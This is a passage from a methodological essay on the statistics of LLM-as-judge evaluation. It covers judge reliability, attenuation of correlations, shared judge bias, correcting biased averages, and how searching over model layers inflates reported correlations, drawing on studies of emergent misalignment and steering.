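*A standard for test reliability in group research* credits this formula to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who published it in 1904, and notes that raising reliability above 0.80 has little further effect on r. The square root of 0.80 is 0.89, so removing the remaining error would raise r by only 12%. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* repeatedly drew smaller subsets of data from pairs of psychological tests and found that the average correlation between the tests fell as their reliability fell, as the formula predicts.

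### Fifty scores for the same answer

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much an LLM judge's scores vary when it scores the same answer repeatedly. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o each answered 29 questions, and two judges, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, scored every answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The ICC, here the reliability of a single score, was 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini. If the projection had no error, a true correlation of 0.90 would fall to 0.79 with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 0.68 with GPT-4o-mini.

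The judges also compared the two answers to each question 50 times. At a temperature of 1, which lets a model's output vary, an average of 13.6% of verdicts went against the same judge's majority verdict. At a temperature of 0, which is supposed to make the output repeatable, the rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini but only to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4, which lowers the ICCs. Across both judges, the standard deviation was about 0.60 points for the random error in a score and about 0.67 points for the differences between questions. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the same error would give a reliability of 0.92. A study whose answers range from harmless to dangerous could therefore get much more reliable scores from the same judge.

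### Averaging scores

The Spearman–Brown formula, which gave the benefit of extra questionnaire items earlier, also applies to repeated judge scores. Averaging k independent scores of an answer divides the error variance by k, so if a single score has reliability R, the average has reliability R/(R + (1 − R)/k), which rearranges to

R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

The table applies it to Yagubyan's two judges. The columns for r show what a true correlation of 0.90 would become if the projection had no error.

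| Scores averaged | Reliability, GPT-4o-mini | r | Reliability, GPT-4.1-mini | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

The formula also applies to human raters. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), groups of three people rated interpretations of interview excerpts, and a single rating had a reliability of 0.49 to 0.55. Averaging three ratings raises the reliability to between 0.74 and 0.78.

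Adding votes improves a judge's reliability more slowly when the noise is concentrated in some of the questions. In Yagubyan's comparisons, a single verdict matched the judge's 50-call majority 86.6% of the time. If every question were equally unstable, a majority of three votes would match about 95% of the time. Three votes matched about 90% of the time, and reaching 95% took 11. Roughly half of the questions were nearly always stable, so extra votes added little there, while the other half needed 15 votes to reach even 90%.

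Judging new answers gives a more precise average score for a checkpoint than judging the same answers again. Suppose the true scores of a checkpoint's answers have a standard deviation of 20 points and the judge's random error has a standard deviation of 10. The average has an error variance of 20²/(number of answers) + 10²/(number of judge calls). With 100 calls, scoring 100 answers once gives a standard error of 2.2 points, but scoring 20 answers five times gives 4.6. In the first design, a judge with no random error would reduce the standard error only to 2.0. Random judge error is therefore a minor problem for studies that average over many answers, but a much larger one for studies that correlate single answers.

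### Why noise is no safeguard

A strong correlation found with a poor judge would not necessarily have been stronger with a good one. Gelman (2017), in *measurement error replication crisis*, calls assuming otherwise the "What does not kill my statistical significance makes it stronger" fallacy. The attenuation formula describes how noise lowers r on average over all studies, but readers mostly see the studies that found a correlation.

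In a study with eight datasets, a true correlation of 0.90 and a reliability of 0.58, noise lowers the typical r to about 0.68 and raises the standard deviation of r from about 0.07 to 0.19, by the formula (1 − ρ²)/√n. About 8% of such studies would still find an r above 0.90, but almost none would with 100 datasets. Haslbeck's *Deconstructing 'Measurement error and the replication crisis'* makes the general point that noise makes overestimates less common at any given sample size, but they remain more common in small samples than in large ones.

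Publishing only significant results removes most of the protection that random error gives against overestimating a correlation. Schimmack (2023), in *Random Measurement Error and the Replication Crisis*, simulated two laboratories that study a true correlation of 0.15 with 50 participants each and publish only significant results. Their outcome measures have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, so by the attenuation formula their correlations should average about 0.13 and 0.11. But with 50 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, so both laboratories publish values nearly twice the true one or higher. When Schimmack paired their significant results, the more reliable measure gave the larger estimate 51% of the time.

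In Schimmack's simulations, noisy measures do not produce larger published correlations than good ones, although an article by Loken and Gelman is often read as implying that they do. Noisy measures do give researchers more chances to find a significant result. About 11% of simulated studies were significant with one measure of reliability 0.5, and about 19% were significant with two such measures and freedom to report either. Two error-free measures of the same outcome would always agree, so the second would not provide another chance. A team that tries two noisy judges and reports the one that gives the higher r benefits from chance in the same way.

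### A repeatable judge can still be wrong

An ICC from repeated calls measures only how consistent one judge's scores are, not whether another judge or people would give the same scores.

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used GPT-4o mini to score 200 samples per task ten times each. The standard deviation of a sample's score across the ten runs was typically 0.04 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the metric. When three LLM judges from different companies scored the same samples, the standard deviation between them was 0.10 to 0.22. Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was between 0.42 and 0.68. Differences in strictness don't fully explain this disagreement, because the judges' rankings of the samples agreed no better than their scores. When judging faithfulness to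 a source text, GPT-4o mini accepted a causal claim only if the source stated it explicitly, while Llama 3.3 70B also accepted reasonable inferences.

The gap is wider in Schreiber and Goldstein's study of emergent misalignment and model size. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 94% of items the same score across three runs at temperature 0 (ICC = 0.977), but it agreed much less with a second judge (α = 0.627, rank correlation = 0.60). If both judges were this repeatable and measured the same thing, their scores would correlate at about 0.98, so most of the disagreement must come from consistent differences in how they score. Schreiber and Goldstein argue that the rank correlation makes their comparisons robust to the choice of judge, but a correlation of 0.60 supports that only weakly.

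A judge's agreement with people can be even lower than its reliability. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) added typos, line breaks and synonyms to judges' instructions and estimated how reliably seven models scored samples across these versions. For generated images, reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, but the correlation with human ratings was close to zero. The correlation with human ratings was between 0.2 and 0.5 for text.

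Agreement between human raters and LLM judges also varies by trait. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared average human ratings of 300 answers with average ratings from a panel of LLM judges. The correlation was 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference. Agreement was substantially better for each model's average score.

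Some of the disagreement between an LLM judge and human raters may come from random error in the human ratings. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, treats the reliability of human reviewers as a ceiling on how well any judge can agree with them. By the attenuation formula, even a perfect judge would correlate at only 0.72 with a single human rating whose reliability is 0.52. In other studies, human error can explain very little of the disagreement. The nine annotators in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) correlated with each other at 0.967 on average, which gives their combined rating a reliability of 0.996.

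*BenGER* also reports the average size of the judge's errors, because a judge that is too strict by the same amount everywhere can still correlate highly with human scores. Such an offset would not change the r between a projection and judge scores, but it would change how many answers fall below a fixed cut-off, such as the score of 30 that Nghiem and colleagues used to define misalignment.

### Reliability figures that describe the answers

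Some reliability statistics need only one set of scores from one judge, so they are easy to report. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that these statistics can't isolate the judge's contribution. Zhu wrote short answers to science questions, each containing a known subset of ten facts, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark each fact as present or absent. The known subsets provided error-free "gold" verdicts to compare with the judge's.

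KR-20, a popular statistic, measures how consistently the items on a yes-or-no checklist rank the answers, so it can be low even when the scorer makes no errors. On the 180 answers that the judge marked in full, KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the gold verdicts, so 0.52 should not be read as the judge's reliability. The judge was wrong on 4.7% of verdicts, and its total scores correlated with the gold totals at 0.92. If its reliability were 0.52, that correlation would not be expected to exceed 0.72.

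KR-20 depends heavily on how much the answers differ. If they all contain about the same number of facts, the checklist has little true variance to detect. In Zhu's simulations, changing the spread of the answers moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 while the judge's error rate stayed at 4.7%. Errors can also raise KR-20. Random errors at the judge's actual rates would have lowered it to about 0.47 on average, but the judge tended to repeat its errors within an answer, which made the items look more consistent.

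Zhu applies the same criticism to Choi and colleagues, who write that a judge with low reliability "lacks fundamental capability" and set the acceptable level at 0.7, because their reliability figure also depends on the spread of the samples. Yagubyan's repeated calls isolate one source of judge error, random variation of 0.60 points, but the ICC calculated from that variation still depends on which answers the judge scored. Zhu therefore recommends reporting any reliability coefficient with the spread of the answers and the judge's error rates against known correct verdicts.

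### Checking a judge on extreme pairs

The choice of answers matters just as much when researchers compare a judge with people. To validate GPT-4.1-mini as a judge of traits, Moskvoretskii and colleagues showed human raters pairs of answers in which the judge had scored one below 20 and the other above 70. One rater agreed with the judge on 109 of 120 pairs and another on 173 of 190, or 91% each.

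Those pairs differ by more than 50 points, so they are the easiest to order. Suppose the typical gap was 60 points, and the difference people see between two answers equals the judge's difference plus normally distributed disagreement. For people to agree with the judge on 91% of pairs, that disagreement must have a standard deviation of about 45 points. The judge would then agree with people on 75% of pairs that are 30 points apart and 59% of pairs that are 10 points apart. If some of the 9% were careless mistakes by the raters, the judge would do better than this on close pairs, but we can't tell from this test how much better.

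Judging errors near a score of 50 matter in this study because the researchers used an answer to build a trait direction only if its trait score was above 50. A repeat of the extraction with another judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, suggests that these errors did little harm to the directions. Each trait's new direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93 with the original (1 means identical). The measured effect of steering depended more on the judge. For an "evil" direction built from dialogues and tested on dialogues, steering raised the average score by 19 points with GPT-4.1-mini and by 46 points with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, although the directions also differed slightly.

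A fairer test would randomly sample the answers the study actually scores, add extra ones near any cut-off, and report agreement separately for close and distant pairs. The researchers chose the 300 answers in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* partly by a milder form of the same selection, sampling across the low, middle and high thirds of the judges' scores. They warn that this widened the range of scores and improved the agreement.

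### Correcting r for noise

Dividing the observed r by √(R_X × R_Y) reverses the attenuation and estimates the correlation between the true values. The correction is legitimate when the errors are independent, the sample is large, and the reliabilities come from repeated measurements in the same study. *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*, a study of yeast, estimates reliability from the correlations between repeated measurements of the same quantity.

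A team that wants to know how well its projection will predict behavior should correct r only for error in the behavior score. Judge noise makes the projection look like a worse predictor than it is, but noise in the projection itself will still affect predictions when a developer uses it. A paper should also report the uncorrected r.

The correction can easily overshoot. If r is 0.70 and the judge's reliability in the study is 0.92, the corrected value is 0.73. Using Yagubyan's reliability of 0.58, which comes from answers of nearly equal quality, would raise the corrected value to 0.92. Small samples also make the correction less accurate, because the reliability estimates are uncertain. In a simulation of psychological tests in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, the true correlation was 0.80 and the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38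 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1.

Selecting for significant results makes the overshoot worse. In Schimmack's second laboratory, a barely significant r of 0.28 is already almost double the true 0.15, and correcting it for a reliability of 0.5 raises it to 0.40. The correction is meant to compensate for noise that lowers the estimate, but this estimate was published because chance had raised it.

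Spearman's correction also fails when the two measurements have correlated errors, which can raise or lower r, as *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error and its estimation* shows. If one judge scores both axes, as in Hunter and colleagues' spillover study, a preference for long answers, for example, could raise r, and dividing by the reliabilities would then inflate it further.

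## Can a judge's biases create a correlation?

A bias that affects two scores does not cancel out of their covariance the way random error does. If a judge rates long answers as more sycophantic and more untruthful than they really are, the two scores will correlate even if sycophancy and untruthfulness are unrelated.

Write the scores as X = U + B and Y = V + B, where B is the shared bias and U and V are everything else. If U, V and B are unrelated, the only thing X and Y have in common is B, so

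Cov(X, Y) = Var(B)

If both scores have the same total variance and the bias makes up a share s of it, then

r = Var(B) / Var(X) = s

If the shares differ, r is √(s_X × s_Y). A bias that makes up 40% of the variance in each score gives an r of 0.40. The overall correlation between sycophancy and untruthfulness in Keough's Gemini audit was equally high, and one judge gave both scores. That correlation may still be real, since flattering answers are often false.

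If U and V have a correlation of ρ, the observed correlation is s + (1 − s)ρ. If s is 0.3, a real correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.58, and one of −0.40 would appear as 0.02.

Averaging over more answers can make the problem worse. Suppose fine-tuning changed the length of each checkpoint's answers, and the judge's reaction to length adds a variance of 10 between checkpoints. Everything else varies independently from answer to answer, with a variance of 90. For single answers, r is 0.10. Averaging 10 answers per checkpoint cuts the 90 to 9 and raises r to 10/19, or 0.53. Averaging 100 raises it to 0.92.

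### Where shared bias comes from

A judge's biases can create a correlation most directly when the same judge scores both variables, as in Hunter and colleagues' spillover study. The judge's overall impression of an answer can affect every score it gives, which psychologists call a halo effect. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analyzed 12,000 judgments in which GPT-4o rated answers on five qualities. A single factor dominated the ratings for correctness, completeness and style, and the published figures imply a correlation of about 0.81 between correctness and style. Some of this correlation may be real, because models that get facts right may also write well, but one judge's scores aren't enough to distinguish that from a halo effect.

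The judge's bias can also affect the trait direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini both to select the answers they built each direction from and to score the effect of steering. If the judge mistook rudeness for malice, it would select rude answers, and the direction would partly represent rudeness. Steering along it would then produce rude answers, which the judge would score as malicious. When they repeated this with another judge, they got nearly the same directions, so a quirk of GPT-4.1-mini is unlikely to explain the result, but both judges could make the same mistake.

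Two studies of personality traits checked their judges against people. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026), the judge only sorted answers into three bins. Four people labeled 100 answers without seeing the judge's score or the trait the prompt requested, and they saw a clear trait in 79%. *PERSONA* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.91 between its judge and three experts on 200 answers, and a judge from a different company did about as well. The researchers chose those answers to cover the full range of each trait, which raises the correlation.

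A projection and a judge score can also correlate because both follow the same feature of the text, even if no judge helped build the projection. If each correlates with answer length at 0.6 and they have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) reports a similar effect in ratings of test questions. Harder questions were longer and led the judge to write longer analyses, which contained more mistakes and lowered the ratings. The researchers corrected for this by including the length of the analysis in a regression. But if length is part of the trait being measured, as when flattery itself makes answers longer, controlling for length removes part of the real relationship.

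A judge can also create a correlation by rewarding tone in incoherent text. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes models trained so hard to be playful that their output degenerated, but they could score high on playfulness because the playful wording remained. A projection that mostly measured how far training had moved the model from its normal state would also correlate with those scores.

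Using a different judge for each variable reduces shared bias but does not eliminate it. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower average correlation, 0.21, for ten judges, and neither model family nor prompt style accounted for the shared errors. If errors made up 40% of the variance in each of two otherwise unrelated scores, error correlations of 0.21 to 0.39 would produce a correlation of 0.08 to 0.16 between the scores.

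The labels that researchers use to check a judge may share its bias. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) gives a method for estimating this overlap, but the method assumes that a single common factor explains everything the judges' errors share. Researchers can relax that assumption for errors shared within a model family if the panel of judges includes at least two families. The paper gives no solution for additional errors shared by the whole panel.

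### An audit of essay graders

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied methods long used to study bias in human examiners to 12 LLM judges and 2,377 student essays, under a preregistered plan. On 977 Brazilian essays marked from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 points below them. Despite this 219-point spread, every judge's correlation with the human scores fell between 0.47 and 0.56, because adding a constant to every score does not change r. On a second set of essays, in English, the spread in the judges' average scores was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%.

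A judge's severity can create a correlation if it changes partway through a study. All five of Sunkavalli's comparisons between model versions showed a shift. The largest was a drop of 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores. Suppose a team is scoring two unrelated traits, and the provider updates the judge halfway through, lowering both scores by 0.74 standard deviations. The shift adds 0.74²/4, or 0.14, to each score's variance of 1 and to their covariance of 0, so r becomes 0.14/1.14 = 0.12. A shift of two standard deviations would produce an r of 0.50. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would have detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time.

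To measure halo, Sunkavalli removed differences in essay quality and judge severity from the sub-scores and correlated what was left. An initial comparison suggested that the judges showed at least as much halo as trained people. But when the judges scored the same traits as people on the same English essays, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. Sunkavalli considers it unresolved how the judges compare with people. There is better evidence that asking for each sub-score in a separate call reduces halo. Doing so roughly halved the leftover correlation among the cheaper judges, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also has its LLM judges assess one criterion at a time to reduce halo.

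Scoring essays repeatedly did little to improve accuracy. In the Brazilian data, random variation between calls accounted for 8% of the variance, and judges' stable disagreements about particular essays accounted for 14%. Averaging ten calls would cut the 8% to less than 1% but leave the 14% unchanged, which is why Sunkavalli concludes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". These stable disagreements can also create a correlation, because whatever makes a judge overrate an essay on one trait may make it overrate the same essay on another.

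### Scales, instructions and choice of judge

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested how much a judge's scores depend on its setup. They combined 10 models with four rating scales and three levels of instructions, and had each combination rate the sentiment or toxicity of more than 500 sentences. Most combinations did well, with average ratings that differed from the human average by 0.11 points on a seven-point scale. But changing only the scale shifted the average rating by up to 0.93 points. A toxicity scale from −3 to 3 caused most of the large shifts, probably because its midpoint reads as "neutral". Among the other scales, the choice shifted toxicity ratings by only 0.07 points on average.

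In a second task, the judges marked 600 answers to hard questions as right or wrong. Their accuracy averaged 96.5%, although the researchers took the judges' consensus as the truth whenever at least 90% of the setups agreed. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer. Switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points. A judge with average accuracy makes 21 errors, so a change that large turns about 12 false rejections into false acceptances. Twelve answers out of 600 hardly matter when half of all answers are wrong, but they could greatly distort the measured rate of a behavior that appears in only 3% of answers.

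When Gemini 3.7 Flash judged answers written by a related model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at least 96.6% of its errors were lenient in every setup. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the judge may favor related models. In a study of several model families, this preference would shift one family's scores together and could create a correlation between families.

A stable average score does not show that r is stable, because r depends on the individual scores, which can change even when the average does not. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts. New instructions that put accuracy first moved the overall score by half a point out of 100 but changed the outcome on 27% of prompts, compared with about 20% when Yorke reran the same instructions.

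### Emergent misalignment rates

A misalignment rate depends on a fixed cut-off, usually 30 out of 100, so small changes in scoring can change the rate a lot. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers under different rules.

| Fine-tuning data | Judge | Rate if only scores below 30 count | Rate if 30 also counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | GPT-4o mini | 26.9% | 42.0% |
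| Unpopular aesthetic tastes | GPT-4o mini | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| Unpopular aesthetic tastes | GPT-5 mini | 8.0% | 12.9% |
| Harmless toilet-themed answers | GPT-4o mini | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Harmless toilet-themed answers | GPT-5 mini | 5.2% | 7.2% |

For the legal dataset, 15% of answers scored exactly 30. When Gupta and colleagues averaged the judge's possible scores, weighted by probability, the rate was 32.7% under both rules. A rate of a few percent is also weak evidence that harmful training data caused the misalignment, because the aesthetic and toilet-themed datasets contained nothing harmful.

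In EMERGE, the benchmark Domingues and colleagues used, two judges from different families score every answer with the same probability weighting. The researchers calculate each judge's change in scores from before to after fine-tuning, which removes much of the judge's constant severity, and then average the two results. They also check whether other cut-offs change the ranking of models. Control models trained on the same prompts with harmless answers showed almost no change, so the test prompts alone do not explain the effects.

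Results still depend on the questions. On the standard eight-question test, models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00, yet on EMERGE their discrimination score rose by 18% of the maximum possible increase. The two measures ranked 21% of dataset pairs in opposite orders. But across all 104 fine-tuned models, the eight-question rate had a rank correlation of 0.84 with EMERGE's average. The same judges scored both, so shared bias may account for some of that agreement. A simple test would be to correlate one judge's eight-question rates with the other judge's EMERGE scores.

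EMERGE also excludes incoherent answers. Coherence fell by 23 percentage points in Ministral-3-14B, the model with the largest increase in misalignment, so its score is based on fewer answers, which may be unusual.

### Correcting an average

A team can correct a biased average if people label some of the answers. For a yes-or-no judge, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let θ be the true share of harmful answers and p the share that the judge flags. If the judge flags a share q₁ of harmful answers and clears a share q₀ of harmless ones, then

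p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 120 of 1,000 answers as harmful. On a separate set of answers labeled by people, it flagged 90 of 100 harmful answers and cleared 95 of 100 harmless ones. The estimated share of harmful answers among the 1,000 is then (0.12 + 0.95 − 1)/0.85, or 8.2%. At that rate, the judge would flag about 74 of 82 harmful answers and 46 of 918 harmless ones, which adds up to the 120 it flagged.

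The usual 95% interval for the raw 12% runs from about 10% to 14% and excludes the corrected estimate. Lee and colleagues' interval, which accounts for uncertainty in both error rates, runs from about 2% to 13%. Most of its width comes from uncertainty in the false-alarm rate, because nearly all the answers are harmless. The team should have labeled about five harmless answers for every harmful one, according to Lee and colleagues' rule for allocating labels.

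Prediction-powered inference also works for numerical scores. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, describe the basic version as

estimate = judge's average on all answers − average of (judge score − human score) on labeled answers

For example, a judge might average 40 on 10,000 answers, while on 200 human-labeled answers it averages 41 and people average 35. The judge scored those 200 answers 6 points higher than people did, so the estimate is 40 − 6 = 34. A tuned version starts from the human average of 35 and adds λ × (40 − 41), where λ is larger when the judge's scores track people's scores more closely. If the judge's scores barely track people's, λ is near zero and the estimate stays close to 35.

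Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the two-error-rate formula in large samples, provided that the labeled answers are a random sample of the whole. The balanced set of 200 in the yes-or-no example is not a random sample. The judge flags 47.5% of the answers in that set and people call 50% harmful, so the basic version of prediction-powered inference would add 2.5 points to the raw 12% and give 14.5%, which is further from the truth. Lee and colleagues show that the two-error-rate formula avoids this bias as long as q₀ and q₁ are the same in the labeled set as in the whole.

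A judge's error rates may differ from one model to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, with q₀ + q₁ − 1 at 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by this quantity, so a small value magnifies any mismatch in the error rates.

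Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. Tuned prediction-powered inference with separate labels got the direction right but overestimated the lead, at 14.9 points. It may even be better to use the labels to measure the models directly. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on human preferences between chatbot answers. For all seven, using the same number of human labels without a judge would have given a more precise estimate.

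### What is missing for correlations

All three papers deal with averages and differences between averages. Correcting every checkpoint's rate with the same q₀ and q₁ subtracts one constant from all the rates and divides them by another, which leaves r unchanged. Subtracting the same average error from every score has no effect on r either. A correction can change r only if it allows the judge's error to vary with the projection.

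In principle, prediction-powered inference extends to this case. If a judge's error is its score minus the human score, then

Cov(projection, human score) = Cov(projection, judge score) − Cov(projection, judge error)

A team can estimate the first term on the right from all its answers and the second from a random labeled sample. To turn the result into a correlation, it also needs the variance of the human scores after removing their random error. As a simple first check, the team can correlate the judge's error with the projection. With 200 independent labeled answers, a 95% interval around a correlation of zero extends about 0.14 in each direction. If errors make up a quarter of the variance in judge scores, an error correlation of 0.14 contributes 0.14 × √0.25, or 0.07, to r.

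That may be precise enough for a study that correlates single answers, but the invented team's claim is about datasets. People would have to score answers from all eight of its datasets, and each dataset would supply only one average error. Even if those eight errors had zero correlation with the projection, the 95% interval would run from −0.70 to 0.70.

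## How much does searching over layers, directions and thresholds inflate the best result?

The invented team calculated r at 32 layers and reported only the highest value, 0.90. Every extra layer gave chance another opportunity to produce a high correlation. If no layer has a real relationship with behavior, each test has a probability α of a false positive. The probability of at least one false positive in m independent tests is then

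1 − (1 − α)ᵐ

With α at 0.05, this is 5% for one layer, 40% for ten and 81% for 32.

### The best of 32 useless layers

This formula gives the chance of a significant result, but not how strong the best correlation will look. For eight data points, one per dataset, the calculation is short. If the projection and the behavior are unrelated and normally distributed, the probability density of r is proportional to (1 − r²)². Integrating this from −c to c gives

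P = (15/8) × (c − 2c³/3 + c⁵/5)

which is the probability that one layer's r lies between −c and c. The strongest of 32 independent correlations lies within those limits only if all 32 do, which has probability P³². Setting P³² to one half gives P = 0.5^(1/32), or 0.979, and solving for c gives about 0.78. Half of all teams that searched 32 independent layers with no signal would therefore find a correlation stronger than 0.78, positive or negative.

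Real layers are not independent, because each one adds its output to the same residual stream. A dataset with a high projection at layer 15 will often have a high one at layer 16. The 32 correlations therefore tend to rise and fall together, and the search is less likely to find a high one by chance than it would be with 32 independent layers. The table shows the effect of the search with eight data points if the 32 layers are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

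| Equivalent number of independent layers | Median strength of the best r | Strength that the best r exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 32 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

With eight datasets, an r of 0.90 has a p-value of 0.002 if the team fixed the layer in advance. If the team picked the best of 32 layers, the p-value is 0.07 when the layers are independent and 0.02 when they are similar enough to be equivalent to eight independent layers. The team can't tell which value applies without measuring how similar its layers are.

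More datasets would greatly reduce this inflation. With 32 independent layers and no signal, the median best r falls to 0.51 with 20 data points and 0.23 with 100. With 240 it is only 0.15, so a team that wrongly counts its 240 related points as independent will also wrongly conclude that its search barely inflated the result.

Searching inflates real correlations too. Suppose the true correlation is 0.60 at every layer. On Fisher's scale that is 0.69, with a standard error of 0.45 for eight points. The highest of 32 independent estimates is typically about two standard errors above the true value, at about 1.60, which converts back to an r of 0.92. The team would correctly conclude that a relationship exists but greatly overestimate its strength.

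### The dead salmon and the brain-behavior correlations

Neuroscientists faced this problem earlier, because a brain scan measures activity in thousands of small volumes called voxels. Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a dead salmon for *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009). They showed it photographs of people, asked it what emotion each person was feeling, and compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 were significant at p < 0.001, including a cluster inside the brain cavity, while chance alone would produce about eight. No voxel was significant after either of two standard corrections for multiple comparisons, even with the permitted error rate relaxed to 25%.

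Many researchers skipped these corrections. In a later journal version of their paper, Bennett and colleagues counted 260 relevant brain-imaging studies in the 2008 volume of *NeuroImage*, and about a quarter reported no correction. At one conference poster session, 33 of 42 researchers had not used one.

Running many tests produces false positives, as the salmon illustrates, and selecting the highest correlations also exaggerates their size. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, noticed that studies frequently reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality. By Spearman's attenuation formula, two measures with reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8 should correlate at no more than about 0.75 on average, even if the true values match perfectly. Many of the studies had calculated a correlation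 in every voxel and then reported it only for the voxels where it was high. Jarrett (2009), in *Do you do voodoo?*, reports that 54% of the surveyed studies used a seriously biased method.

Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the fMRI correlations were grossly inflated but attributed the inflation to small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. With 20 participants, only voxels with an r of at least 0.68 reach p < 0.001. The two explanations lead to different remedies. Measuring the selected voxels again in new participants removes the selection bias, and recruiting more participants for the original study reduces it. A team that picks the best of 32 layers using eight datasets needs to use more datasets and also to test the chosen layer on new ones.

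Kriegeskorte and colleagues described the same error in 2009 as circular analysis. Makin and Orban de Xivry define it as using the same data to choose what to test and to test it. In their example, which involves no search for a maximum, a treatment has no overall effect on a group of neurons, so the researchers split the neurons by their activity before treatment. The neurons that started low now seem to increase their activity, but this can happen without any effect, because a neuron with an unusually low first reading will usually have a higher second one. Researchers would make the same mistake in a steering study if they split prompts by their unsteered scores and reported that steering helped the worst ones. *Discussion of “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”* (2009) points out that these errors are ordinary selection bias, which is not new or specific to brain imaging.

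### Three corrections on five p-values

Suppose a team tests one projection at a fixed layer against five traits and gets the invented p-values below, sorted from smallest to largest. The other columns give the limit under each correction when α is 0.05.

| Rank | Trait | p | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe advice | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | Sycophancy | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
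| 3 | Made-up facts | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 4 | Deception | 0.038 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 5 | Rudeness | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni's correction divides α by the number of tests. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of any false positives in the set, at or below α, which is 5% here. With five tests, the limit for each trait is 0.05/5 = 0.01, and only the p-value for unsafe advice meets it.

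Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with α/5, the next smallest with α/4, then α/3, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. The results for unsafe advice and sycophancy pass. The result for made-up facts fails because its p-value of 0.032 is above α/3 (0.0167), so the procedure stops there.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's. Suppose k of the five traits have no real relationship with the projection. Just before the first of those k is tested, at least k traits remain untested, so its limit is at most α/k. The probability that any of the k p-values falls below α/k is at most α. Since Holm's limits are never stricter than Bonferroni's, there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity.

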